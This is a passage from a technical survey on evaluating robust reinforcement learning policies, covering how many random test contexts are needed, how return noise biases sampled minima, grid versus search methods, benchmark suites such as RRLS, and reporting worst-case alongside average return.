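| 1 | 20% | 14 |
| 2 | 4% | 74 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 373 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1,871 |

Parameters that don't contribute to the failure don't affect K, but the shape of the set does. An ℓ1-ball would exclude the failures in every row except the first.

One failure is enough to lower the sampled minimum, but an engineer may want several to find their cause. Chen and Zhou, in their work on sampling from constrained sets, show that collecting n samples from a region with share p takes n/p draws on average, so collecting five failures from a region of 2 per cent takes an average of 250. For a 95 per cent chance of at least five failures, an exact binomial calculation gives 456 draws. An explicit formula from Alamo and colleagues is easier to compute but more cautious, giving 595.

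K also has to increase if the designer retrains a policy after each failed test and then tries again. With K = 149, a policy that fails on just over 2 per cent of the set has a 5 per cent chance of passing one test. Ten such policies in a row would have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false pass. Alamo and colleagues solve this by making each test larger than the last. If a policy must succeed in every sampled context to pass, the k-th test needs

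(1/p) × ln(π²k² / (6δ))

contexts, rounded up. For p = 2 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, this gives 175 contexts in the first test, 336 in the fifth and 405 in the tenth. The tester has to draw new contexts every time. The chance of ever passing a policy that fails on more than 2 per cent of the set then stays below 5 per cent, however many attempts the designer makes.

If the tester wants a 95 per cent chance of hitting a 2 per cent region in every one of 20 uncertainty sets, a union bound raises K from 149 to 297. The test then needs 5,940 rollouts per policy instead of 1,000. In half-cheetah, that is about as many simulated steps as it takes to train the policy.

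## What happens when the same parameters give different returns?

In many tasks, the same context can give different returns, although the previous two sections assumed it always gives the same one. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists several sources of variation, including random decisions by the policy, simulated noise and random starting states. For example, the return can change if a robot starts leaning slightly forward or a sensor misreads a joint angle, even if mass and friction stay the same.

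The joint failures in half-cheetah also add randomness, and the amount depends on the context. They add none if the failure probability is 0 or 1, but if it is 0.5, a rollout of 500 steps has about 250 dropped commands, with a standard deviation of 11. In minitaur, a rollout ends as soon as the robot falls, so one badly timed failure can eliminate most of the return.

The policy may also add randomness. Xie and colleagues train with soft actor-critic, an algorithm whose policies draw each action from a probability distribution. A tester can remove this randomness by always using the distribution's mean, but Xie and colleagues don't say whether they did.

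### Bad parameters or bad luck

The true worst case is the lowest expected return J(c), but the test takes the lowest of 50 single returns, each of which can differ from J(c) by chance. Policy A from the previous section returns 0 on 2 per cent of the set and 100 elsewhere. Suppose a policy C returns 0 in 2 per cent of its rollouts and 100 in the others, whatever the context. A's true worst case is 0, while C's is 98, because its expected return is 98 in every context. With one rollout per context, both policies have a sampled minimum of 0 in 64 per cent of tests and 100 in the rest. Sampling more contexts this way cannot distinguish them, because their single returns have the same distribution.

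Running each context twice with different random seeds does separate them. A's two returns always agree, whereas C almost never fails twice in the same context. More generally, if r and r′ are the two returns from a context, then

variance due to luck ≈ mean of (r − r′)² / 2

variance due to context ≈ covariance of r and r′ across the contexts.

The published half-cheetah results don't separate the variation due to context from the variation due to luck. The standard deviation of about 323 estimated for SIRSA in the previous section includes both. If luck causes half of the variance, the lowest expected return among 50 contexts would average about 4,360. If luck causes all of it, every context would have an expected return equal to the sampled mean, 4,872.

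*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats variation between rollouts of a trained policy and variation between training runs as separate kinds of unreliability. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) compares the two in simulated control tasks and finds that testing on a limited number of rollouts adds little variance compared with retraining. This is reassuring for average returns, but it doesn't apply to the lowest of 50 single returns, because luck does not average out there.

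### How noise lowers the minimum

Suppose all 50 contexts have an expected return of 100, and single returns are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10. The true worst case is then 100. If one return is sampled from each context, the lowest is expected to be about 100 − 2.25 × 10 = 77.5, where 2.25 is the factor for 50 normal draws from the previous section.

Averaging m rollouts in each context divides the standard deviation by √m. With 30 rollouts, the number Tanabe and colleagues use, the standard deviation falls to 1.83 and the expected minimum rises to about 95.9. Testing more contexts lowers the expected minimum. With 200 contexts and one rollout in each, it is 72.5, even further from the true minimum.

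van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves the general result for maxima. The highest of several noisy averages is, on average, at least as high as the highest true mean, and usually higher. For minima the error points downwards. It is most severe when all the contexts are equally good, because any of them can then become the minimum through bad luck. If one context is far worse than the rest, it will almost always be the minimum, and its own good and bad luck balance out over many tests. No formula corrects the error in every case, since the size of the correction depends on the unknown true means.

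### Why the two errors don't cancel

Testing too few contexts makes the sampled minimum higher than the true worst case, while noise in the returns lowers it. Whether the two errors cancel depends on the task.

In the one-parameter example from the previous section, expected returns span 100 points. The lowest of 50 returns averages about 2 points above the true worst case without noise, but about 7.5 below it when the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The upward and downward errors would cancel on average at a standard deviation between 3 and 4, but a tester has no reason to expect that value. In the eight-parameter example, the lowest return averages 58 points too high without noise and about 52 too high with the same noise.

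Noise also makes bad results less conclusive, because a single return of 0 may come from an unlucky rollout in an ordinary context rather than from the true worst case.

### Policies with noisier returns

If two policies both have an expected return of 100 in every context, but their returns have standard deviations of 10 and 20, their expected sampled minima are 77.5 and 55. A policy that is worse in every context can even score higher. For example, one with an expected return of 90 and a standard deviation of 5 has an expected sampled minimum of 78.8, slightly above the first policy's 77.5.

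*Beyond Expected Return* (2023) distinguishes environments where randomness affects all policies equally from those where the spread of returns depends on the policy. A designer has to choose between a high expected return and reproducible returns only in the second kind of environment.

Whether to penalise a policy for noisy returns depends on how much a single bad run matters and where the noise comes from. The penalty is appropriate if one bad run can wreck the robot, whether the cause is a heavy torso or a badly timed joint failure. It is misplaced for a sorting arm that repeats a harmless task thousands of times a day, because the good and bad runs average out. It is also misplaced if the noise comes from the test itself, for example from random actions that the designer will switch off before using the policy.

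### What the guarantee now covers

The earlier argument about the lowest of K returns still holds if each draw includes both a context and the randomness of one rollout. With K = 50 and 95 per cent confidence, the chance that a new rollout in a new context returns less than the sampled minimum is at most 5.8 per cent.

When the same parameters can give different returns, a claim based on the sampled minimum applies to new rollouts but not to expected returns. Policy C has an expected return of 98 in every context, and it has a 36 per cent chance of completing 50 rollouts without a failure, which gives a sampled minimum of 100. Every context's expected return is then below the sampled minimum. The claim about new rollouts remains true, since only 2 per cent of them return less than 100.

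We can make a weaker claim about expected returns if we assume that, in every context, at least half of rollouts return no more than the expected return, as with normal noise. If a share q of contexts has an expected return below the sampled minimum, then at least q/2 of new rollouts must fall below that minimum. The guarantee limits the share of such rollouts to 5.8 per cent, so q is at most 11.6 per cent. Policy C doesn't meet the assumption, because only 2 per cent of its rollouts fall below the average.

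### More contexts or more repeats

With a fixed number of rollouts, a tester who repeats each context more often can test fewer contexts. Financial analysts face the same choice when they use nested simulation to estimate portfolio risk. They draw market scenarios, then run further simulations within each scenario to estimate the portfolio's value. The scenarios correspond to contexts, and the inner simulations to repeated rollouts.

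Much of this research estimates the probability of a large loss. For a control policy, the equivalent is the share of contexts whose expected return is below some acceptable level. *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (Gordy and Juneja, 2008) explains that noise spreads the estimates out without changing their mean, which usually makes extreme losses look too common. In the example where every context has an expected return of 100, the true share below 90 is zero, but 16 per cent of single rollouts and 2.3 per cent of four-rollout averages are below 90.

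Broadie, Du and Moallemi (2011), in *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation*, set out the best split when every scenario gets the same number of repeats. With n contexts and m repeats, the variance of the estimate is roughly v/n and its bias roughly b/m, where v and b are constants that depend on the problem. For a budget of k = nm rollouts, the mean squared error is

vm/k + b²/m²,

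which is lowest at m = (2b²k/v)^(1/3). The number of repeats should therefore grow as k^(1/3) and the number of contexts as k^(2/3). If the budget grows eightfold, the tester should use four times as many contexts and twice as many repeats.

The constants matter as much as the exponents when splitting a simulation budget between scenarios and repeats. For a budget of a million simulations, the exponents alone give 10,000 scenarios with 100 repeats each. In an example from *Sample Recycling Method* (2021), the optimised constant gives 760 scenarios with 1,316 repeats each.

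*Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) cites a result that nearly the whole budget can instead go to new scenarios, with about one simulation in each, if the expected value changes smoothly enough from one scenario to the next. This requires an estimate that combines neighbouring scenarios, since simulations in one help estimate the expected value in the others. The result does not justify taking the lowest raw return as the worst case, and it would not suit tasks where the expected return changes abruptly, such as peg insertion.

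These results concern a share of contexts. Allocating rollouts is harder when estimating the minimum, as the next table shows for 1,500 rollouts with a noise standard deviation of 10. The middle columns give the average error when the lowest context average is used to estimate the true worst case. As a separate example, the last column gives the chance that no tested context lies in a failure region filling 2 per cent of the set.

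| Contexts × repeats | Error if all contexts are equal | Error if return varies by 100 along one parameter | Chance of missing a 2% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 × 1 | −33.6 | −22.7 | under 0.1% |
| 300 × 5 | −12.9 | −5.7 | 0.2% |
| 100 × 15 | −6.5 | −0.8 | 13% |
| 50 × 30 | −4.1 | +1.3 | 36% |
| 15 × 100 | −1.7 | +6.2 | 74% |

No row is best in every column. Running many repeats on a few contexts gives accurate averages but may miss the bad contexts, while running few repeats on many contexts gives a minimum that mostly reflects bad luck.

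### Rerunning the worst contexts

A tester can avoid much of this conflict by giving more rollouts to the contexts that need them. Broadie and colleagues add simulations one at a time, each in the scenario where it is likely to change the estimate most. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) describes this as the scenario whose estimated mean is closest to the loss threshold, relative to the error in that mean. In Broadie and colleagues' experiments, their method was up to a hundred times better than competing methods.

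For the minimum, a simple version has two stages:

1. Run the policy once in each of many contexts and keep the contexts with the lowest returns, for example the lowest ten of 50.
2. Run each of these 30 more times with fresh random seeds, and average only the new returns.

The tester has to use new seeds because a simulator with the same seed would repeat the same random outcomes. The tester also has to discard the first returns, because the contexts were chosen for those low returns.

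Keeping the ten contexts with the lowest returns, instead of just the lowest one, makes it less likely that the worst context is missed. Suppose one context has an expected return of 70 and the other 49 have expected returns of 100, again with a standard deviation of 10. The worst context gives the lowest single return about three times in four, but it is among the lowest ten about 98 per cent of the time.

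Taking the lowest of the ten new averages brings back some of the downward error. If all contexts have an expected return of 100, the expected value of that lowest average is about 97.2. The tester can remove the remaining error by running the selected context another 30 times and reporting only the average of those 30 runs, which has an expected value of 100. The whole procedure takes 50 + 300 + 30 = 380 rollouts, compared with 1,500 for running every context 30 times.

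Any remaining bias makes the worst-case estimate too high. Van Hasselt proves that if one sample is used to pick the apparent best option and an independent sample is used to measure it, the result is on average no better than the true best. For a minimum, the final average is therefore, in expectation, no lower than the true worst case. It will be too high if the tester picked the wrong context or never drew the worst one. With one rollout per context in the first stage, a context where the policy fails in one rollout out of ten has a 90 per cent chance of looking harmless. Several rollouts per context in that stage would make such a context easier to find.

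*Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures* (Lesnevski, Nelson and Staum, 2004) presents a more formal method for estimating the worst expected loss over a finite list of scenarios. After each stage, the algorithm discards every scenario whose average loss is so far below another's that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, then runs more simulations of the remaining scenarios. It keeps the earlier results in its averages, so the bias remains, but the final confidence interval allows for it.

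In a test on a financial option with 64 scenarios, the algorithm with 30 screening stages needed between 4.5 and 43 times fewer simulations than a standard procedure without screening. The reduction was largest when the answer had to be precise. With only two stages, the number of simulations depended heavily on the size of the first stage. When a rough answer was enough, a first stage of 200,000 simulations per scenario brought the total to about three times that of the standard procedure, because most of the simulations went to scenarios that a smaller first stage would have ruled out.

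Such an interval, applied to the K sampled contexts, gives a lower limit on their lowest expected return, which restores a guarantee about expected returns. If the limit has a 2.5 per cent chance of being too high, and the tester allows another 2.5 per cent for an unlucky choice of 50 contexts, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 7.1 per cent of the set has an expected return below the limit. The interval assumes that the averages are roughly normal, which requires many rollouts if the policy fails rarely but badly.

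## Would a grid or an active search find worse cases?

Instead of drawing test contexts at random, a tester can space them evenly over the set (a grid) or use the returns so far to decide where to test next (a search). For some problems, a computer can calculate the worst case from a model without running the policy. These alternatives can find worse cases than a random sample, but they support different claims.

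### A grid of ten values per parameter

Tanabe and colleagues tested their policies on a grid containing every combination of ten equally spaced values of each uncertain parameter. This gives 10, 100 or 1,000 contexts for one, two or three parameters. They ran each policy 30 times in each context, averaged the returns, and reported the lowest and the mean of these averages. Averaging first reduces the effect of noise on the minimum but requires many rollouts, 30,000 per policy with three parameters. At up to 1,000 steps per rollout, the test can total 30 million simulated steps, six times as many as the policy's training took.

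A grid works best if the return changes monotonically with each parameter, meaning that raising one parameter while the others stay fixed either never raises the return or never lowers it. In a box-shaped set, each parameter of the worst context can then be moved in turn to one end of its range without raising the return. This leads to a corner of the box with a return as low as the true worst case. A grid that includes both ends of every range contains all the corners, so its minimum is exact, apart from noise. In the earlier three-parameter example, the lowest of 1,000 random returns was still too high by an average of 9 per cent of the return's range.

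Checking only the eight corners would have found that minimum. The argument requires a box, because in an ℓ1-ball no context has every parameter at its extreme, and the worst context can lie anywhere on the surface.

The grid also has to include the ends of the range. In the earlier example with pegs from 0.0144 to 0.0206, 50 random draws missed policy N's failures above 0.0205 in 44 per cent of tests. Ten equally spaced pegs that include both ends always reveal the failures. But if the ten pegs start at 0.0144 and go up in steps of a tenth of the range, the largest is about 0.0200 and N passes every time.

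This seems to have happened in practice. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* uses a grid to search for bad contexts during training. In a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, the torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 16.0 and the right foot mass from 0.1 to 8.0, but the highest values among the reported worst cases are 14.41 and 7.21. All the reported values fit a grid that starts at the lower limit, rises in steps of a tenth of the range, and stops one step short of the top. Such a grid misses the 19 per cent of the set where at least one mass is above its highest grid value. The return may well be even lower there, because the worst context for the initial policy had both masses at their highest grid values in all ten training runs.

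The same results are some evidence against monotonicity. After one round of retraining, the worst context changed in six of the ten runs, and none of the six new worst contexts was a corner of the grid. Four of them combined the lightest foot with a torso mass between 8.05 and 12.82. Noisy returns may explain some of this.

### What a grid can miss

Ten evenly spaced values that include both ends of a parameter's range are 11 per cent of the range apart. Suppose a robot shakes until it falls over at leg masses that make up 5 per cent of the range and lie between two grid values. With three parameters, the grid has 1,000 points but only ten different leg masses, so it misses the problem. Fifty random contexts contain 50 different leg masses and have a 92 per cent chance of including a bad one. Repeating the grid test doesn't help, because it uses the same contexts.

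A grid therefore doesn't show that at most a small share of the set does worse than the grid minimum. It can limit how far the true worst case falls below that minimum if the tester knows how quickly the return can change. Suppose the return changes by at most 10 points when no parameter moves by more than 1 per cent of its range. Every context is within 5.6 per cent of a grid point in each parameter, so the true worst case is at most 56 points below the grid minimum.

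Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, prove a similar result for random draws. They consider opponents that disturb a robot, but the argument also works for contexts. If the return can change only so quickly between contexts, every context close enough to the worst one has a return within the chosen gap of the worst return. If such contexts fill at least a share p of the set, the earlier formula for K, with p in place of ε, gives the number of draws needed to find one.

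With three parameters and the worst context in a corner, p can be as small as 0.056³, or 0.017 per cent. The tester would then need about 17,500 random draws to be 95 per cent confident of coming within 56 points of the worst return. A grid of 1,000 contexts is certain to come that close.

Dong and colleagues say the limit is often hard to estimate. A robot that falls over beyond a certain stiffness has no useful limit.

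The plain mean over a grid also differs from the average over the set. With three parameters, 488 of the 1,000 points have at least one parameter at the end of its range, so the mean gives the edges too much weight. The tester can correct most of this by halving a point's weight for each parameter at an end.

The number of parameters is the greatest obstacle to a grid search. Eight parameters with ten values each give 10⁸ contexts, or three billion rollouts at 30 per context. At 1,000 rollouts per second, testing one policy would take 35 days. Testing only the 256 corners would be quick, but it assumes that return is monotonic in each parameter.

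### Standard test suites

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) turned the grid test into a shared benchmark, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite. It has six tasks in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Five tasks have test sets with one, two and three uncertain parameters, and the sixth, balancing a pole on a cart, has sets with one and two. The parameter ranges come from Tanabe and colleagues. The table shows the three-parameter sets, with each parameter's standard value in brackets.

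| Robot | First parameter | Second parameter | Third parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass, 0.1 to 3.0 (0.33) | Front left leg mass, 0.01 to 3.0 (0.04) | Front right leg mass, 0.01 to 3.0 (0.06) |
| Half-cheetah | Friction, 0.1 to 4.0 (0.4) | Torso mass, 0.1 to 7.0 (6.36) | Back thigh mass, 0.1 to 3.0 (1.53) |
| Hopper | Friction, 0.1 to 3.0 (1.00) | Torso mass, 0.1 to 3.0 (3.53) | Thigh mass, 0.1 to 4.0 (3.93) |
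| Humanoid | Torso mass, 0.1 to 16.0 (8.32) | Right foot mass, 0.1 to 5.0 (1.77) | Left thigh mass, 0.1 to 8.0 (4.53) |
| Walker | Friction, 0.1 to 4.0 (0.7) | Torso mass, 0.1 to 5.0 (3.53) | Thigh mass, 0.1 to 6.0 (3.93) |

The ranges are wide and rarely centred on the standard robot. The hopper's standard torso mass is outside its test range, so the test never includes the standard hopper.

The suite has a function that turns an uncertainty set into a list of test environments on an evenly spaced grid. One setting controls the number of values per parameter, and each set has a default list so that different laboratories can test the same environments. The policy then runs several times in each environment. In their own comparison, Zouitine and colleagues ran it five times per environment instead of 30, which saves time but makes the minimum return noisier.

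A second group of sets contains forces on parts of the robot's body instead of masses and friction. The half-cheetah has six force components, each ranging from −3 to 3, so a grid with ten values per component would have a million points. The suite can also run a policy against an opponent that trained alongside it. Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking methods by this result, because the methods' opponents had different powers.

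Newer suites cover more kinds of disturbance. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks in which the tester can disturb the robot's sensor readings, rewards or commands, or the environment. The disturbance can be random noise, a lasting change to the robot (such as a torso length of 0.5 instead of 0.3), a change in its surroundings, or an attack by an opponent, which can be any algorithm. In one version, the opponent is a language model that receives the task description, the current state and the reward, and returns a false sensor reading.

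RobustRLlib, from 2026, adds delays in the control loop and changes in what the robot sees, such as misleading visual cues. Chen and colleagues also include 17 robust training algorithms so that researchers can compare them under the same conditions. The library's 273 test conditions reveal weaknesses that a sweep over three masses would miss, but a policy may do even worse under conditions between or beyond those listed.

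### Searching for a bad context

A search uses the returns measured so far to choose the next context. A simple one starts at the centre of a box-shaped set and changes one parameter at a time. It tries each parameter at both ends of its range and keeps the end with the lower return, or leaves the parameter at the centre if the two are equal.

In the earlier eight-parameter example, the simple search reaches the true minimum exactly after 16 rollouts, while the lowest of 50 random returns was on average 0.58 above it.

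The search succeeds because each rollout shows which direction is worse. Suppose instead that a policy returns 0 when three particular parameters are all in the worst fifth of their ranges, and 100 otherwise. Changing one parameter at a time from the centre never produces a failure, so the rollouts give no indication of which direction is worse. Fifty random draws have a 33 per cent chance of finding a failure.

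Two more sophisticated methods are common:

- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the returns so far. For every untested context, the model gives a predicted return and a measure of uncertainty. The next rollout goes to a context where the prediction is low or very uncertain, and its result updates the model. This can save many rollouts if neighbouring contexts have similar returns.
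- Evolutionary search tests a batch of random contexts, then draws the next batch around those with the lowest returns. CMA-ES, a popular version, also adapts the spread and direction of the draws, so it can stretch them along a valley of low returns.

Any search can stop at a local minimum and miss a worse context elsewhere. Tanabe and colleagues met this problem in training, where they search by following the slope of a neural network's predicted return. In a task with a pole of uncertain mass, their policies had an average worst-case return of 577 when trained with one candidate for the worst context, 822 with five, and 907 with ten. The difference between one and ten candidates is about 2.1 combined standard errors, so the extra candidates probably helped.

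Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, make the related criticism that training against opponents leaves blind spots because the opponents only approximate the worst case. Part of their remedy is to sample from a collection of simulated environments, favoring those where the current policy does badly.

### Collecting worst cases one by one

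*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* builds a policy from a growing list of bad contexts. Its method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy for one context, starting with the standard one.
2. Combine it with the earlier policies. In each state, estimate how much return every action would bring in each listed context, and choose the action whose lowest estimate is highest.
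3. Search the uncertainty set for the context where this combined policy does worst.
4. Stop if the return there matches the estimate. Otherwise, add the context to the list and train for it next.

For tasks with continuous states, the method approximates the choice in step 2 and, in unfamiliar states, falls back on a policy trained by domain randomisation.

The paper compares two ways of doing step 3, CMA-ES and a grid, on 11 tasks with two or three parameters. It scores the finished policies on a scale where 0 is the worst-case return of a policy trained only on the standard robot, and 1 is that of Tanabe and colleagues' method. The average score was 2.04 ± 0.11 with the grid and 1.88 ± 0.26 with CMA-ES. The grid scored higher on nine tasks, lower on one and the same on one, so CMA-ES showed no advantage with so few parameters. Its advantage should appear with more parameters, where a grid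 becomes impossible.

This comparison doesn't show which method finds worse contexts. The searches took place during training, so they produced different policies, and the final scores came from a grid, which may have favoured the policy trained against grid points. A direct comparison of search with random sampling would freeze one policy, give each method the same number of rollouts, and rerun the worst context each one found with fresh random seeds. The rerun is needed because a search on noisy returns tends to pick contexts that scored low partly by chance.

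### What a search result means

If a search finds a context with a low expected return, the true worst case is at least that bad, and the engineer has a specific failure to study. But the search doesn't show how common such contexts are. The volume guarantee requires independent draws, and a search chooses each context based on earlier returns. If a search tests 500 contexts and none returns less than 60, the tester can't use the formula with K = 500, because the search may have run most of its rollouts near one local minimum while 30 per cent of the set returns 40.

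Restarting the search from new random contexts improves the chance of finding the worst region. If a share b of starting points leads to that region, R independent searches all miss it with probability (1 − b)^R. When b is 10 per cent, ten searches all miss it 35 per cent of the time, and 50 searches all miss it 0.5 per cent of the time.

### Calculating the worst case

A calculation can give a value that no context in the set falls below, which neither sampling nor searching can do. It is practical when the problem has a manageable number of states and actions, and the set is rectangular (each state and action varies independently). For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value V(s) of starting in state s then satisfies

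V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ min Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

The outer sum is over actions a, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses a. The minimum is over the allowed probabilities p of moving to each next state s′. A computer can start with V = 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. With γ below 1, each round multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls, γ is 0.9, and the nominal model says it never falls. Its value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Now let an opponent control 5 per cent of the probability at each step. The opponent will use it to make the robot fall, so the worst-case value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V, which gives V ≈ 6.9.

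*Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2025) extends this kind of calculation to the average reward per step, where no discount factor shrinks the errors. The method needs samples only from the nominal model, and halving the error takes roughly four times as many. The method still assumes a finite number of states, a rectangular set, and a policy that can eventually get from any state to any other under every allowed model.

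Sets built from physical parameters usually aren't rectangular. Treating the states separately still gives a valid lower bound for them, but it can be far too low. Suppose a robot has to pass two obstacles, with success probabilities θ and 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The true worst chance of passing both is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Letting θ differ between the obstacles gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

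Schnitzer and colleagues offer several such approximations, ranging from fast but loose to slow but tight. They also pool observations from transitions that have the same formula, which narrows the range of possible probabilities before the calculation starts.

The number of states is harder to overcome. In Zouitine and colleagues' suite, the half-cheetah's state has 17 numbers and the humanoid's has 376. Dividing the range of each of the half-cheetah's numbers into ten intervals would give 10¹⁷ states. The state of the pole on a cart has only four numbers, so the same division gives a manageable 10,000 states, but a guaranteed bound would also have to allow for the rounding error.

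### Using a random sample and a search together

The table compares the methods for a fixed policy, ignoring noise.

| Method | Contexts tested with three parameters | Contexts tested with eight parameters | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, K = 50 | 50 | 50 | With 95% confidence, at most 5.8% of the set does worse |
| Grid of ten values | 1,000 | 100,000,000 | The exact worst case of a box if the return is monotonic, or a limit on the gap if its rate of change is known |
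| Search | Tester's choice | Tester's choice | The true worst case is at least this bad |
| Calculation | None | None | No context in the set does worse |

For a simulated robot with several uncertain parameters, a random sample followed by a search is usually the best available option. The tester can proceed as follows:

1. Draw K random contexts, run the policy, and record the sampled minimum and mean.
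2. Start a search from each of the lowest few contexts, and from any corners that look dangerous on physical grounds.
3. Rerun the worst context found with fresh seeds, and report its average return separately from the sampled figures.

Suppose the lowest of 50 random returns is 80 and the search finds a context that reliably returns 15. The tester then knows that a severe failure exists and, with 95 per cent confidence, that contexts with returns below 80 make up at most 5.8 per cent of the set. If the search finds nothing below 78, that is mildly reassuring, but the search could still have missed a severe failure if returns do not fall gradually towards it. The sampled mean should include only the random contexts, because the search favours contexts with low returns.

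With a larger budget, the tester can start an independent search from every random context instead of only the lowest few. Suppose a failure fills 0.1 per cent of the set, but the return slopes down towards it from 10 per cent of the set. Fifty random draws would hit the failure only 5 per cent of the time. If every search that starts on the slope reaches the failure, searching from all 50 draws would find it 99.5 per cent of the time. At 20 rollouts per search, this takes 1,000 rollouts. The volume argument also applies to starting points, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that at most 5.8 per cent of all possible starting points would lead the same search to a return lower than the lowest it has found.

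## How should worst-case and average return be reported together?

A results table should include both the sampled minimum and the sampled mean, because two policies can be close on one and far apart on the other. Tanabe and colleagues report both worst-case and average return for all 19 of their tasks, so we can check how often the two measures disagree.

### Two measures, different winners

The table compares M2TD3, the paper's max-min algorithm, with domain randomisation on six of the tasks. Each value is the mean over ten trained policies, with one standard error.

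| Task | Uncertain parameters | Worst case, max-min | Worst case, randomisation | Average, max-min | Average, randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum 1 | Pole mass | 822 ± 113 | 318 ± 110 | 966 ± 25 | 932 ± 11 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | Friction | 3,140 ± 100 | 3,190 ± 80 | 3,890 ± 60 | 5,930 ± 180 |
| Ant 2 | Torso mass, leg mass | 4,130 ± 110 | 1,640 ± 130 | 5,440 ± 50 | 6,320 ± 90 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | Friction, torso mass | 2,610 ± 160 | 2,120 ± 130 | 4,350 ± 50 | 5,790 ± 150 |
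| Small HalfCheetah 1 | Friction, narrower range | 5,270 ± 120 | 6,760 ± 180 | 6,000 ± 150 | 8,110 ± 170 |
| Small Hopper 1 | Friction, narrower range | 2,880 ± 320 | 3,420 ± 110 | 2,960 ± 310 | 3,440 ± 100 |

In Pendulum 1, where a cart balances a pole, max-min training and domain randomisation have similar average returns, but max-min training has a far better worst case. In HalfCheetah 1, their worst cases are only 50 points apart, but domain randomisation's average is about one and a half times as high. In Ant 2 and HalfCheetah 2, the method with the better average has the poorer worst case.

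Max-min training and domain randomisation each lead on both worst-case and average return in six of the 19 tasks. In the other seven, max-min training has the better worst-case return and domain randomisation has the better average.

Many of these gaps are small compared with their errors. By the earlier threshold of 2.1 combined standard errors, Small HalfCheetah 1 is the only case where one method clearly wins on both measures. Domain randomisation's lead in Small Hopper 1 is only about 1.5 standard errors on each measure, so it could be chance. The disagreements are better supported, since five of the seven pass the threshold on both measures, although one, a pendulum with two unknown masses, only just passes.

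An average can also hide near-total failure. Tanabe and colleagues trained some pendulum policies with only the standard pole mass. These policies scored 1,000 with that mass and averaged 734 over the whole range, but scored 24 in the worst case.

A policy can also improve on the worst case but perform poorly on average. Zouitine and colleagues tested robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains a policy against an opponent that disturbs the robot. They scaled the scores so that a policy trained only on the standard robot gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. In half-cheetah, the adversarial method scored 0.13 on the worst case and −1.3 on the average. In three of five tasks, its average was lower than that of the policy trained only on the standard robot.

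### Reading the two columns

A policy that leads on both worst-case and average return also leads on any weighted combination of the two, but it can still be worse in many contexts. Suppose policy G returns 60, 70 and 95 with a light, a standard and a heavy torso, while policy H returns 50, 85 and 84. G has the higher minimum (60 against 50) and the higher mean (75 against 73), but H is 15 points better on the standard robot. If most real robots are close to standard, H is the better choice.

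If the columns disagree, the designer has to decide how much average return to give up for a better worst case. In Ant 2, max-min training gives up 880 points of average return and gains 2,490 in the worst case. In HalfCheetah 2, it gives up 1,440 and gains only 490. A single score could settle the matter:

score = w × worst case + (1 − w) × average

With w = 0.5, max-min training scores higher than domain randomisation in Ant 2 (4,785 against 3,980) but lower in HalfCheetah 2 (3,480 against 3,955). The ranking reverses at w = 0.26 in Ant 2 and w = 0.75 in HalfCheetah 2.

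A single score that gives worst-case return weight w and average return weight 1 − w is the expected return of a machine that has the policy's worst parameters with probability w and random parameters from the set otherwise. Few engineers would put that probability as high as 26 per cent. Someone who prefers max-min training in Ant 2 probably believes that a very low return comes with damage the reward doesn't measure, such as a broken leg. That is a judgement about how bad a failure is, and a single score hides it in the choice of w. Reporting the two returns in separate columns leaves the judgement to the reader, and a paper can help by also giving the weight at which the ranking changes.

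A third method sometimes makes the choice easier. Tanabe and colleagues tried a softer version of their algorithm, which trains on all the candidate contexts and gives more weight to those that are often the worst. In Ant 1, it had a worst case of 4,080 and an average of 4,780, compared with 3,840 and 4,510 for the original. These differences are only 1.3 and 1.5 combined standard errors, but if they are real, the softer version is better than the original for this task, however one weighs the two measures. Domain randomisation remains an option because its average is higher (5,250), though its worst case is lower (3,510).

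### Minimum first or mean first

A test on several sets produces many returns, and turning them into one worst-case figure usually takes both minima and means. The order in which the tester takes them changes the result. Suppose a policy gets these returns in three sets of three contexts:

| Set | Returns | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 80, 40 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 |
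| 3 | 100, 100, 10 | 10 | 70 |

The mean of the set minima is 36.7, the lowest set mean is 60, and the lowest return of all is 10. If each set describes the robot arms in one factory, these figures answer different questions:

- The mean of the set minima shows how badly the worst arm does in a typical factory.
- The lowest set mean shows how the least productive factory does overall.
- The lowest return of all shows how badly any arm does in any factory.

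The choice of worst-case statistic can reverse the ranking of two policies. A policy that always returns 50 beats this one on the mean of the set minima and on the lowest return overall, but loses on the lowest set mean.

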